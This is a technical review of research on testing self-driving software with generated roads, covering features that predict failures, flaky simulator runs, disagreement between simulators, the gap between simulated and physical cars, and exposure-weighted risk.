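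ITEP4SDC is the successor to ITS4SDC. It uses the same kind of network, but adds the curvature at each segment to the angle and length. To get the curvature, it takes three neighbouring points on the road and calculates

$$\kappa = \frac{4A}{d_{12}\,d_{23}\,d_{13}}$$

where $A$ is the area of the triangle they form and the $d$ values are the lengths of its sides. This is the curvature of the circle through the three points. EagleSemble simply divides the angle by the length, which gives nearly the same value. Curvature therefore adds little new information, though it may make the pattern easier for a network to learn.

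### What failing roads have in common

In March 2026, Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues examined which features are associated with failure, using 6,122 SensoDat tests, half of them failures. They write that they included every failing test, but half of 6,122 is 3,061, and SensoDat lists 12,654 failing tests. They don't explain the difference.

The researchers started with 19 features of the road and 181 features of the drive, such as the average and maximum of each sensor reading. Their method, instance space analysis, plots each test as a point on a map that separates failures from passes as far as possible. For the map, they kept the 16 features that had a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, with the pass or fail verdict. They then grouped similar features, tried combinations with one feature from each group, and kept the combination that best predicted the verdicts.

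This left ten features:

| Road feature | Correlation with failure | Drive feature | Correlation with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.71 | Maximum altitude | 0.47 |
| Area covered by curves | −0.46 | Maximum steering input | 0.44 |
| Variation in turn angle | −0.42 | Minimum steering value | −0.42 |
| Smallest turn angle | 0.36 | Variation in steering | 0.39 |
| Largest turn angle | −0.35 | Variation in stability control activity | 0.35 |

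Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a typical failing road has a long straight, where the car picks up speed, followed by a sharp bend. Roads with one bend after another were easier, probably because they kept the car slow. The researchers attribute the altitude readings to the car's body tilting in fast turns.

Length has by far the strongest correlation with failure. Shorter roads failed more often, and length alone accounts for about half the variation in the verdicts (0.71² is 0.50). Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that length doesn't affect the driving directly. A classifier could therefore score well on SensoDat by separating short roads from long ones, but do badly on another generator's roads if their lengths differ for other reasons.

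The radius of the tightest turn, the best predictor in SDC-Scissor's data, isn't among the 16 features that passed the first filter. BeamNG.AI drove in both cases, but SDC-Scissor's roads were random, while SensoDat's came from generators that search for difficult roads. If nearly all of those roads contain a tight bend, its radius can't distinguish failures from passes.

The researchers then trained five kinds of classifier on 80% of the tests and evaluated them on the rest. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tests that failed) and recall (the share of failing tests that the classifier flagged). The random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, performed best.

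| Features used by the random forest | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Road only | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend using both road and drive features to predict verdicts without running the tests. This can't work for a new test, because drive features such as the maximum altitude and the steering record don't exist until the car has driven the road, and by then the simulator has also produced the verdict. The researchers note this when they define the features, but don't address the contradiction. Some drive features may even be consequences of the failure, for instance if the car bounces as it runs off the road. The usable result is the 0.89 for road features alone, which is still good for a classifier that needs no simulation.

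### When the driving software changes

Developers run regression tests because their software has changed, but a classifier learns from the failures of the old version. Khatiri and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained classifiers on one driver and tried them on another, using the same set of roads. Classifiers trained on Driver.AI were right about BeamNG.AI for only 35% to 45% of the roads, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the other direction, accuracy was 44% to 56%. These are two entirely different drivers, so an ordinary software update would probably reduce accuracy less.

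Changing the car could also matter. Güllü and colleagues note that tyres, suspension and stability control all affect which roads cause a failure, and they advise collecting new data for each vehicle. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues say that testers would also need to retrain their classifiers for a new driver or simulator. Changing the OOB tolerance may matter less. When Güllü and colleagues varied it between 20% and 100%, no verdict changed, because a car that had slid that far usually kept sliding.

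The competitions don't test for this problem, because they include no verdicts from before and after a software change. They also omit an obvious alternative to a classifier, which is to start with the roads that failed on the old version. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization* (SANER 2026) includes past failures in its ranking. But neither past failures nor a classifier trained on them is likely to find the roads that the old version passed and the new one fails. These are the failures that regression testing most needs to catch, and a ranking based on the old version would tend to put them last.

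Retraining may require few simulated roads, at least for a driver that fails often. Khatiri and colleagues also tried a classifier that was first trained on only 60 simulated roads and then updated with each new result. In six hours it found 256 failures, almost as many as the 265 found by the one trained on more than 5,600 roads. But the driver in this experiment failed on nearly half of random roads, so the first 60 would have included about 27 failures to train on. For a better driver that failed on 2% of roads, the first 60 would include about one failure.

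## Does the same road give the same result on a second run or in another simulator?

Software engineers call a test flaky if its result can change between runs with the same software and settings. If a car leaves its lane on one run of a road and stays in it on the next, neither result is much use for predicting anything else. Two runs can differ in several ways, even though the tester controls the whole simulated world.

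### Why two runs differ

The simulator and the driving software are usually separate programs that exchange images and commands, and the timing of this exchange can vary. In asynchronous mode, the simulator runs as fast as it can and handles requests as they arrive, so an image may reach the driving software slightly earlier or later than on the last run. At 20 images a second, software that misses an image has to steer by one that is 50 milliseconds older, and a car at 70 km/h travels almost a metre in that time. At lower frame rates, a missed image causes a longer delay. Synchronous mode reduces the problem by making the simulator wait for the software before each step.

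Messages can also get lost. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, connected a pedestrian warning system to a simulator that sent sensor data every 40 milliseconds. The receiving program was too slow and missed about one in five messages, so they ran each test 20 times and used the most common result.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as further sources of variation. With concurrency, several calculations run at once and may finish in a different order each time. Computers round their results, so adding the same forces in a different order can change the last digit. Thousands of later physics steps can enlarge that difference.

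The driver itself may also behave randomly, though *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found no randomness in the two neural-network drivers it tested. They gave the same output for the same input, but the input varied, partly because both simulators add random noise to the camera images.

Such differences matter most when the car is close to its limit, where a small change can turn a pass into a failure. For example, the car was 26% outside its lane on one of Peltomäki and colleagues' two nearly identical roads and 99% outside it on the other.

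### How often the verdict changes

Amini and colleagues ran random tests ten times each in five set-ups, using synchronous mode and fixing every random setting they could. Four set-ups had a small town with a junction and other traffic. The fifth was the competition set-up, in which BeamNG.AI drives alone on a generated road. The table gives their results for lane keeping.

| Driver and surroundings | Tests whose verdict changed | Failures, one run per test | Failures, at least one of ten runs |
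|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot, town | 60 of 1,000 | 203 | 611 |
| Pylot in CARLA, town | 12 of 1,000 | 0 | 12 |
| Transfuser in CARLA, town | 40 of 100 | not measured | not measured |
| BeamNG.AI, town | 669 of 1,000 | 240 | 669 |
| BeamNG.AI, competition roads | 9 of 1,000 | not measured | not measured |

On the competition roads, fewer than 1% of the tests switched between passing and failing. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of the tests in their road experiments for SDC-Scissor were flaky, depending on how they defined a failure.

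Even these low rates could affect a large share of the failures. If the car fails on 3% of roads in a given run and 0.9% of roads are flaky, up to 30% of the failures may not repeat. Amini and colleagues also used random roads, while generators search for roads close to the driver's limit, where verdicts should change more often. The researchers' score for the competition roads averaged the car's position over the whole drive, so a brief slide affected it less than it would affect the usual out-of-bounds check.

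The rate for BeamNG.AI may not apply to camera-based drivers either. Transfuser, a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands, was much flakier at lane keeping than Pylot, which combines several networks with a conventional controller. Amini and colleagues suggest the controller corrects some of the networks' errors. They didn't test DAVE-2, which is also a single network.

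They conclude that CARLA is less flaky than BeamNG, but their numbers for CARLA's autopilot are inconsistent. If 611 tests failed at least once and only 60 changed their verdict, the other 551 must have failed all ten times. Running each test once should then have produced at least about 551 failures, but it produced 203. Subtracting 203 from 611 suggests that at least about 400 tests changed their verdict, close to the minimum of about 430 that the same subtraction gives for BeamNG.AI in the town.

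According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin observed that one third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky (*Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, 2025).

A failure that doesn't repeat may still be real. Two researchers on Amini's team watched repeated runs of 40 flaky CARLA tests. In one test, the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, all the runs looked plausible. For example, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and avoided it in others. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues discarded the flaky tests from their SDC-Scissor dataset. Doing this makes a dataset cleaner but may remove the roads that best show where a driving system reaches its limit.

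### What single runs do to a search

A search that simulates each road once tends to favour roads that scored high by chance. Suppose that on each of 200 equally difficult roads, the car's greatest distance from the lane centre averages 1.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m between runs. The highest of the 200 distances will be about 2.05 m, which for the example car is a failure at an OOB tolerance of 0.50. The search will then breed new roads from this one, although the car would probably pass on a second run.

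Amini and colleagues compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. For lane keeping with BeamNG.AI in the town, the repeated search found 669 failing tests and the single-run search found 240. This shows how much a single run can miss, but not that repetition is the best use of time, because the repeated search used ten times as many simulations and the worst of ten results can't be better than the first.

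They believe that earlier comparisons between generators remain valid, even if the absolute failure counts may be wrong, because researchers usually repeat whole searches and compare the results statistically. However, repeating the search doesn't remove the bias towards a generator that produces many borderline roads, since it has more opportunities to get a failure by chance than one that produces a few very hard roads.

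Flaky tests also affect the data used to predict failures. In their report on the 2025 test selection competition, Birchler and colleagues call simulators prone to non-determinism, but they scored the tools on verdicts already recorded in SensoDat. If 1% to 5% of those tests are flaky, as in the SDC-Scissor experiments, roughly 330 to 1,630 of SensoDat's 32,580 verdicts could change on another run. When Birchler and colleagues published the dataset, they encouraged others to repeat the tests and compare the results.

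### Repeating, averaging and predicting

The most direct remedy is to run each test several times and report how often it fails. If a road makes the car fail with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $n$ runs include both a pass and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a road fails one time in ten, two runs will show both a pass and a failure only 18% of the time. Ten runs will show both 65% of the time, so the inconsistency still goes unnoticed for about a third of such roads.

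Repeating runs quickly uses up testing time. The winning generator of the 2023 competition simulated about 278 roads in three hours with BeamNG.AI, and at ten runs per road it would have managed about 28. Rerunning only its 43 or so failures, four times each, would have added just under two hours. This would expose failures that don't repeat, but not roads that passed by luck. Heavier simulators take much longer. Transfuser needed 12 minutes per run, so even 100 tests took about 200 hours. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA tends to run slower than real time, and that one run took over two hours for a few minutes of simulated driving.

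A tester can also average over similar roads. If 2 of 8 roads in one cell of a feature map fail, the failure rate for that kind of road is 25%, and one lucky run changes it only moderately. But the average doesn't show whether two roads always fail or all eight fail occasionally.

Amini and colleagues tried to predict which tests needed repeating. They counted a test as flaky if its scores varied noticeably between runs, even if its verdict didn't change, and trained classifiers on each test's settings and first-run scores. The best classifiers recognised 76% to 93% of the flaky tests, depending on the set-up, and 89% to 100% of the tests they flagged were flaky.

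For Pylot, the classifier reduced the number of simulations for 1,000 tests from 10,000 to 3,631, with slightly worse results than running every test ten times. A simple rule that repeated a test for as long as its scores differed needed 7,391 simulations. But the classifier's training data came from 10,000 simulations, which would take about 39 days at Pylot's average speed. A tester would need to run about 1,600 further tests before the classifier saved that many simulations. For BeamNG, the classifier needed slightly more simulations than the simple rule. A tester would probably also have to train a new classifier for every combination of driver and simulator.

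### The same tests in two industrial simulators

A result that repeats perfectly in one simulator may still depend on how that simulator works. Borg and colleagues tested this by running PeVi, a system that warns the driver about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. They varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

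They ran a genetic algorithm 40 times in each simulator, which produced 400 dangerous scenarios per simulator, and then replayed every scenario in the other simulator. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect them.

| Scenarios found in | Violations there | Also violations in the other simulator | Same verdict in both, out of 400 |
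|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 211 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 376 (94%) |

Whether the simulators agree therefore depends heavily on which one the search used. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car no longer came dangerously close to the pedestrian, and 45 because PeVi detected the pedestrian. A search selects scenarios that look unsafe in its own simulator, so some of them will look unsafe only because of that simulator's peculiarities.

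The likely causes of the failures also differed between the simulators. Decision trees trained on the results linked PreScan's violations mainly to the car's speed, and most of Pro-SiVIC's to the pedestrian's direction and speed, so an engineer who used only one simulator could have looked for the wrong weakness. The only consistent finding was that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more led to a violation.

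Borg and colleagues found that distances were more consistent between the simulators than time to collision, which depended on simulated sensors. This is mildly encouraging for the out-of-bounds criterion, which is also based on the car's position. But when the driving system uses a camera, the car's position depends on simulated images too.

### Combining the verdicts of two simulators

*Two is Better Than One* proposes using two general-purpose simulators as "digital siblings". The researchers generated 10,260 roads with DeepHyperion, some in BeamNG and the rest in the Udacity simulator, then ran each road in the other simulator. They sorted the roads into a feature map by number of turns and sharpest bend. For each cell of the map, they multiplied the two simulators' failure rates to get a combined failure probability. If the roads in a cell fail 80% of the time in BeamNG and never in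 Udacity, the combined probability is zero.

They compared the results with those from a third simulator, a digital twin built to copy a particular 1:16 scale car. They tested two versions of each of three neural-network drivers, one using plain simulator images and the other using images altered to resemble photographs. The table shows how closely the failure rates across the map correlated with those in the digital twin.

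| Driver and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination did better than both siblings in four of six cases, though by 0.01 or less in two of them. It did better than the weaker sibling in five of six, which helps a tester who doesn't know which simulator is weaker. But the tester has to run every road twice and train the driver for both simulators.

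Multiplying the two simulators' failure shares can also underestimate the share of roads that fail in both. If the same five of ten roads fail in each simulator, half the roads fail in both, but the product is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The siblings approach combines results only after a separate search in each simulator, and each search may have spent its time on failures that occur only in that simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) addresses this with MultiSim, which runs each new road in two simulators during the search. Its genetic algorithm favours roads that differ from earlier ones and on which the car strays far from the lane centre in both simulators, by similar distances.

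They give the example of a 70 m road with three bends. The driver failed on it in BeamNG and in Donkey, the digital twin in the earlier study, but stayed in its lane in Udacity. The sharpest bend has a curvature of 0.24. If that is per metre, its radius is about 4 m, far too tight for the competition rules. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how sharply each simulated car can turn.

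To check the failures that MultiSim found, Sorokin and colleagues ran a sample of them five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

The 47% is a reason for caution about results from a single simulator, but it isn't directly comparable with the 70%, because failures from a single simulator had to recur in two others, while MultiSim's had to recur in only one. If each extra simulator independently confirmed 69% of failures, about 47% would pass two checks, so the extra check could explain almost the whole difference. MultiSim's advantage over digital siblings is clearer, because failures from both were checked in one further simulator, and MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures on average.

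Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them. The classifier raised the median number of valid failures and made the results vary less.

### What requiring agreement removes

Suppose 25 of 100 roads would make a real car fail. Simulator A models tyre grip well, and simulator B models camera images well. Eight of those 25 roads cause failures in both simulators, seven only in A, five only in B and five in neither. Each simulator also produces false failures on ten other roads, two of which are the same in both.

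| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures reported | False failures reported | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| B fails | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Both fail | 8 | 2 | 17 |
| Either fails | 20 | 18 | 5 |

Requiring the simulators to agree removes most false failures, but it also removes 12 real ones that only one simulator models well enough to show. That may be a good trade if the next step is an expensive track test. If missing a failure is worse than investigating a false one, the tester should also look at the roads on which the simulators disagree.

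Repeating the runs would not remove the two false failures that the simulators share, or reveal the five failures that neither shows. Both simulators might, for example, treat a banked bend as flat, or draw perfect lane markings where the real ones have faded. Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three of their simulators indicates a true defect in the driving software. Such agreement is good evidence that the failure doesn't depend on the details of one simulator, but all three could still be wrong in the same way. Their simulators also aren't fully independent, since Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. The researchers also gave all three the same sunny weather, asphalt and grass to make the tests comparable.

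## Do failures found in simulation also occur in physical cars?

The only direct way to check a simulator against reality is to run matching tests in simulation and on a physical car. The result depends on whether the tester compares the driving software's predictions (such as steering angles), its path, or its failures. Software that makes the same predictions or follows the same path in both settings may still fail different tests, and someone who uses a simulator to find failures needs the failures to match.

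### A small car and its simulated twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues drove their 1:16 scale car at up to 5 km/h round an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide, with three right bends and one left. They built the simulated track from a photograph of the physical one and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the physical camera's.

They tested three neural-network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each design twice, once on 30 laps a person had driven in the simulator and once on 30 physical laps. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the road in the setting they were trained in, simulated or physical.

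The researchers trained an estimator to work out the physical car's lateral position from camera images. This required thousands of images labelled with exact positions, which only the simulator could supply. They made the simulated images look like photographs using CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to convert one kind of image into another without matching pairs of examples. They then trained the estimator on the converted images with the original position labels. To check it, they placed the car by hand at five known distances from the middle of the road. The average error was 2.3 cm, about 4% of the road's width.

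The steering angles over the 50 laps showed no statistically significant difference between the simulated and physical cars for any of the three designs. But this compares how often each angle occurred, not how the networks reacted to matching images. Any car that stays on this track needs roughly the same mix of angles, so the result is weak evidence that the two cars drove alike.

The physical car corrected its steering more often than the simulated car and followed a less smooth path. The difference in lateral position was statistically significant for all three designs, but it was large only for Chauffeur and negligible for Epoch. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the differences come from noise in real images and the delay between a steering command and the car's response.

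The networks' steering predictions were also more uncertain in the physical car. The researchers measured uncertainty by how much the predicted steering angle varied when they ran a network many times on the same image, with a different random part of the network switched off each time.

### Failures on altered images

None of the networks failed under normal conditions, so the researchers altered the camera images during the drives. They used 19 corruptions, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They also used adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern calculated to push the network's steering to one side. The experiment consisted of 642 one-lap drives, half in the simulator and half on the physical track. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the failures in which the car left the road and couldn't get back.

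| Alteration | Drives in each world | Failures in simulation | Failures in the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 (39) | 43 (41) |
| Blur | 75 | 54 (36) | 62 (57) |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 (50) | 53 (49) |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 27 (21) | 38 (36) |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 (6) | 10 (8) |
| All corruptions | 285 | 197 (152) | 206 (191) |
| Adversarial images | 36 | 32 (28) | 22 (22) |

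Stocco and colleagues conclude that failures due to corruption were more frequent and more severe in the physical car. Their numbers support the claim about severity much better than the one about frequency. The physical car had only 9 more failures in total than the simulated car, but 39 more from which it didn't recover. Most of that increase of 39 came from blur and from changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Epoch failed slightly less often in the physical car.

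Adversarial images did less harm in the physical car than in simulation. Chauffeur stayed on the road in all 12 physical laps with these images, but in only 4 of 12 simulated laps. The researchers think this is because real images vary more and contain noise, which makes a precisely calculated pattern less effective.

The researchers also compared the simulated and physical results of each test, using a severity score based on whether the car recovered and how early in the lap it left the road. The scores were identical in 58% of the corruption tests. The physical result was worse in 27%, and the simulated result was worse in 15%.

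Requiring identical scores is strict, because two failures in different parts of the track count as a mismatch. The pass-or-fail verdicts agreed more often. In a follow-up of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 61 also passed in the physical car. Together with the totals in the table, this implies that about 179 of the 197 tests that failed in simulation, or roughly nine in ten, also failed in the physical car. This figure is approximate because the published counts differ from one another by a test or two.

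This agreement is good but less impressive than it looks, because 72% of all the physical corruption tests failed, so tests picked at random would have failed at about that rate. The study also used separately trained networks of the same design for simulation and the physical car, so it doesn't show whether one trained network would fail the same tests in both.

### Choosing which tests to repeat physically

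Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed in the physical car. Stocco and colleagues wanted to find these failures without repeating every test in the car, so they selected the tests in which the network's uncertainty in the simulator was above the median. These 42 tests included 21 of the 25 failures. A random selection of the same size would have included about 12.

All four missed failures were severe. The researchers report a loss of 5%, which is the share of all 86 tests, but the method missed 4 of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. Their estimate of about 13 hours saved looks too high. They give an average of five minutes per test, and at that rate the 44 tests they dropped would have taken less than four hours.

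The car's lateral position in the simulator didn't help to select physical tests, even though most search methods rank generated roads by it. A road where the simulated car comes close to the edge therefore isn't necessarily the best one to try physically.

### One trained network in both worlds

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separately trained networks by training one DAVE-2 network on real images and using it in every test setting. They also tested a more conventional driving system, which detects obstacles with lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) and plans a path around them. Both systems had to stay on the road and avoid obstacles on indoor tracks.

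Besides full simulation and fully physical tests, the researchers tried two setups that combined simulated and physical elements. In one, the physical car moved, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, known as mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. The table shows how many runs failed.

| Driver and track | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Fully physical |
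|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar driver, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar driver, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A tester who relied on the simulator would have tried to fix a fault in the camera network that didn't occur in physical runs, and would have missed a fault in the lidar driver that occurred in half its physical runs. On a track with easier obstacles, both drivers passed every run in every setting.

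The simulated car also turned left too sharply, with a radius 0.81 m smaller, on average, than the physical car's 1.79 m. But a more accurate model of the car's movement would have done little to correct the wrong test results. With the physical car's movement and simulated images, the camera network still failed every run, and it passed once it had real images. When the researchers gave the lidar driver the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs in both simulation and the physical world. The failure rates are imprecise because each setting had only three to eight runs, but a change from five failures in five runs to none is unlikely to be chance.

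### Testing on stored images

Showing a network stored images takes far fewer resources than letting it drive. In offline testing, a tester compares the network's steering angle for each stored image with the angle that a human or an autopilot chose. In online testing, the network drives, so each of its commands affects the next image.

Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, ran offline and online tests in the simulator PreScan. They extended the work to three networks and 90 scenarios in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed online if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two results differed in 46% of scenarios for the network Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda.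 In 150 of the 152 cases where they differed, the network passed offline and failed online.

Small errors can add up when a car drives. If the front wheels of a car with wheelbase $L$ point too far to one side by an angle $\delta$, then after a distance $s$ the car is off course by about

$$y = \frac{s^2 \tan\delta}{2L}$$

A constant steering error of one degree moves a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase 1.5 m sideways over about 22 m of travel, which takes 2.6 seconds at 30 km/h. Offline testing can't show whether the network would correct this drift, as a good driver would, because the stored images come from a car that stayed on course.

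Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and objected to how Haq and colleagues had measured offline errors. Averaging errors over a whole drive can hide the mistakes just before a failure if the steering was good for most of the drive. The autopilot that supplied the correct steering angles had also taken a different path from the network, so it had seen different images.

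The replication used only the last three seconds before the car left the road, and took the correct steering angle from the most similar image in the training data. In the simulator, offline testing then missed 2 of Autumn's 18 failures, compared with 11 when it averaged over the whole drive. The researchers also applied their method to a small physical car, where the offline and online verdicts for Autumn agreed in 30 of 36 cases.

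This is convincing evidence that the averaging caused much of the disagreement. But it doesn't mean offline testing can replace driving, because a tester can identify the last three seconds before a failure only after the car has failed.

### Can simulated images stand in for real ones?

Haq and colleagues also compared the networks' errors on simulated images with those on a video from a real road. They matched simulated sequences to parts of the video with similar steering angles. The average error differed by 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 2.0 for Chauffeur and 0.6 for Komanda. Since all three differences were below their limit of 2.5 degrees, they called simulated data a reliable alternative to real data.

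That limit is generous, because the networks' average errors on the real video were only 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees. For Chauffeur, the difference between simulated and real images was therefore larger than its average error on real ones.

Many of the matched images also looked quite different, even though the steering angles were similar. In their replication, Stocco and colleagues used CycleGAN to make photographs of their small track look simulated, changing the road's appearance but not its shape. They then compared each network's errors on the photographs and on the converted images.

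| Network trained on real images | Average difference in error, matched by steering angle | Average difference in error, converted with CycleGAN | Sequences within 2.5 degrees, matched | Sequences within 2.5 degrees, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.0° | 1.5° | 74% | 39% |
| Chauffeur | 1.5° | 0.5° | 84% | 90% |

Conversion clearly helped Chauffeur. The evidence for Autumn is mixed: the average difference fell, but fewer sequences stayed within the limit. A separate statistical comparison was more favourable. Autumn's errors on real and simulated images differed greatly, relative to their spread, in 30 of 31 sequences when images were matched by steering angle, and in none when they were converted. The comparison isn't quite fair to Haq and colleagues' method, since their images showed public roads and the converted ones showed a single small track.

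Testers can also convert simulated images to look real. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that conversion in either direction can add false details, takes extra computing time, and doesn't correct how the simulated car moves. Mixed reality avoids most of these problems. On the track with difficult obstacles, the camera network's path differed from its physical path by up to 3.25 m in full simulation and up to 0.30 m in mixed reality. But a mixed-reality image is mostly a real photograph, so testers still need a physical car and track.

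### A full-size car on a public street

The only full-size car in these studies is a Volkswagen Passat. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested it at 20 km/h on a public street with three bends, parked cars and no lane markings. A network based on DAVE-2 steered the car in some tests, and a lidar-based driver did in others.

The researchers collected 72 artificial disturbances, such as blur, snow and missing lidar points. They applied these first to recorded sensor data, then to live data while the car drove. Some were too slow for live use. One snow model took about 36 seconds per lidar scan, while the limit was 0.2 seconds. The study shows how well tests on recorded data predict physical driving. It included no simulated drives, so it doesn't show how well a simulator predicts physical driving.

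Tests on recordings predicted failures on the street moderately well at best. For the camera network, the correlation between steering error on recordings and failure rate on the street was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both ranked the disturbances in the same order. None of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the street. A filter that keeps only fine detail barely changed the steering on recordings, but the car collided near the end of the route when driving with it. Artificial raindrops caused eight times as much error on recordings as the filter did, yet the car completed the route with them at full strength.

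The lidar driver's failures were even harder to predict from lost detections, with a correlation of 0.40. Random noise made it fail at every strength despite removing less than 4% of its detections, while thinning out the lidar points removed about a quarter of them and did no visible harm. The researchers noticed that parked cars sometimes vanished briefly from the driver's data, which probably kept it from settling on a path. Such gaps don't show up in an average over all detections. The study reports one outcome for each disturbance and strength, so some results might change on a second drive.

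Artificial disturbances were useful for training, however. The researchers retrained the camera network with disturbed copies of its training images and then tested it in a real car on a wet road, in low sun, and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen. The retrained network completed all 12 drives, and the original completed one. The artificial images must have had something in common with the real conditions, even though many of them looked unrealistic. Both networks drove on the street where the researchers had collected the training data, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

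### Nobody has built the generated roads

None of the studies cited here built roads from a generator or drove a full-size car on equivalent ones. In *Mind the Gap!*, the researchers kept the same track and altered only the images, so the results don't show whether a road that makes a simulated car fail would also make a physical car fail. Stocco and colleagues themselves said the use of test generators for real driving was unexplored. One reason is the difficulty of building several tracks by hand, which Lambertenghi and colleagues called impractical in their 2025 study.

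The same study contains the closest thing to a physical test of road shape. Before putting down lane markings, the researchers had the small car follow lists of points across the bare floor and the simulated car follow the same lists. Their paths differed by up to 7 cm on a straight and 38 cm in a sharp turn. The researchers chose the paths themselves, and there was no lane to leave, so this wasn't a pass-or-fail test. But the simulation was least accurate in sharp turns, which many generators look for.

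None of the physical experiments tested failures in which a driver such as BeamNG.AI takes a bend too fast and loses grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the 1:16 scale car at 5 km/h could hold a bend with a radius as small as 25 cm, and the Passat at 20 km/h could hold one as small as 4 m. The experiments provide evidence about drivers that misread their sensor data, but not about whether a simulated car starts to slide at the same speed as a physical one.

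A driver that gets the road's geometry in advance wouldn't need a painted road for such a test. The Passat's satellite positioning is accurate to about 2 cm, so a similar car could follow a generated road across empty tarmac while a program checked its recorded position against an imaginary lane. A network that steers from camera images would need the lane to appear in them, and mixed reality could draw it there. Lambertenghi and colleagues drew virtual lane markings over images from their moving car and found that the markings were off by 1 to 17 pixels on average, depending on the car's position and direction. They measured only the alignment and didn't have a network steer by the markings.

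## Can generated road tests show how safe a car will be on real roads?

Generated road tests cannot show this on their own, because a generator searches for roads on which the car fails, no matter how rare those roads are in real traffic. To estimate risk, a tester needs road situations in the same proportions as the car will meet them, or a way to correct for the difference afterwards.

The share of generated roads on which a car fails depends on the test generator as well as the car, so it isn't a failure rate for the car. In the 2024 competition, BeamNG.AI failed on 46% of OptAngle's roads and 13% of CRAG's with the same settings.

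### Weighting failures by exposure

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, measure a car's risk as the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn at random from all those it will meet in use. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the tester cares about, such as leaving the lane. If the tester sorts the scenarios into $n$ groups, the risk is

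$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \, Op_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure in group $i$, and $Op_i$ is the group's exposure, meaning the share of real scenarios that belong to it.

As an invented example, suppose that sharp bends make up 0.1% of the road sections a car drives, and that it leaves its lane in 30% of them. On all other sections, it leaves its lane once in 100,000. The overall rate is

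$$0.001 \times 0.3 + 0.999 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00031$$

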